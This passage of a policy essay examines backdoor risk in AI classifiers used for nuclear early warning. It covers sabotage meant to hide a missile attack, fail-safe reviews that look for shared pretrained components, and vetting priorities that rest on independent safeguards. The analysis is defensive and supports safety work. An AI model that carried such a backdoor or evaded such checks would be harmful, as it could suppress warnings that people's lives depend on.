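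This check works even if nobody knows the trigger or suspects the builder. Software from a different supplier should choose the sample, and the display should hide the classifier's label so that the crew makes its own judgement. The crew would also have to review the sample within a minute or two, or the radars might detect the missiles first.

### Reviews of the whole system

The team that certifies a satellite classifier may never learn that the radar classifier uses the same pretrained model, so somebody has to examine both. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands each managed part of the American warning equipment, which made it hard to believe that anyone was treating it as a single system.

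Fail-safe reviews could fill this gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* describes them as periodic, comprehensive reviews of a country's nuclear weapon systems that look for vulnerabilities and ways to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. A country can review its own systems without negotiating with anyone. Congress required one independent American review in the 2022 defence authorisation act.

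In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct new fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. It argues that AI affects many connected systems rather than acting as a separate piece of hardware. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test new technology adequately, but AI may make all three assumptions wrong.

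The proposal is well suited to finding common causes, and reviewers would not need to understand a network's weights to do it. They could list the supplier, pretrained components, data sources and simulator for every model in the warning chain, and look for names that appeared more than once. They could also trace whether each command post still received data that had not passed through the fusion software.

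But the number of connected systems is a problem. Shanahan notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. He wants studies to also cover the conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence networks that influence nuclear decisions, but warns that no current model or simulation can capture how the whole enterprise would behave in a real crisis. Reviewers might therefore identify a shared part without knowing how far its failure would spread.

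A review of that breadth would probably also miss a backdoor planted by a skilled builder, and its findings could go out of date the next time a contractor retrained a model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the reviews are meant to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Governments would have to add the prevention of missed warnings to that purpose, or reviewers might approve a system that an attacker could stop from giving a warning.

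### How much vetting a contained classifier needs

Two of Lin's conditions for lower-risk uses of AI are that people can separate the AI from the rest of the system and that independent safeguards can limit the damage if it fails. A satellite classifier meets both if separately built radar software can raise the alarm without it and officers can see the two results side by side. Suppose the chance that somebody has sabotaged the classifier to hide an attack is 1 in 100, and the radars have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the attack. The chance that both happen and the attack goes undetected is then 1 in 100,000.

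Fusion software that controls everything the officers see has no such safeguard. To reduce its risk to 1 in 100,000, vetting would have to make sabotage of that software a thousand times less likely than sabotage of the satellite classifier. An agency with a limited budget should therefore vet the makers of the fusion software and of any shared simulator or pretrained model before closely vetting the makers of a well-separated classifier.

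Lighter vetting is easiest to justify for a classifier that could only cause false alarms, because officers could check other sensors before acting. It is harder to justify for one that could hide missiles, because leaders would lose several minutes waiting for the radars to detect them. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner than intercontinental ones and destroy many of the radars and command posts that the later checks depend on.

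The classifier's certificate should list the safeguards that justified the lighter vetting. If the Space Force later replaced the direct sensor displays with a single fused picture, the approval would no longer be sound, even though nobody had changed the classifier.
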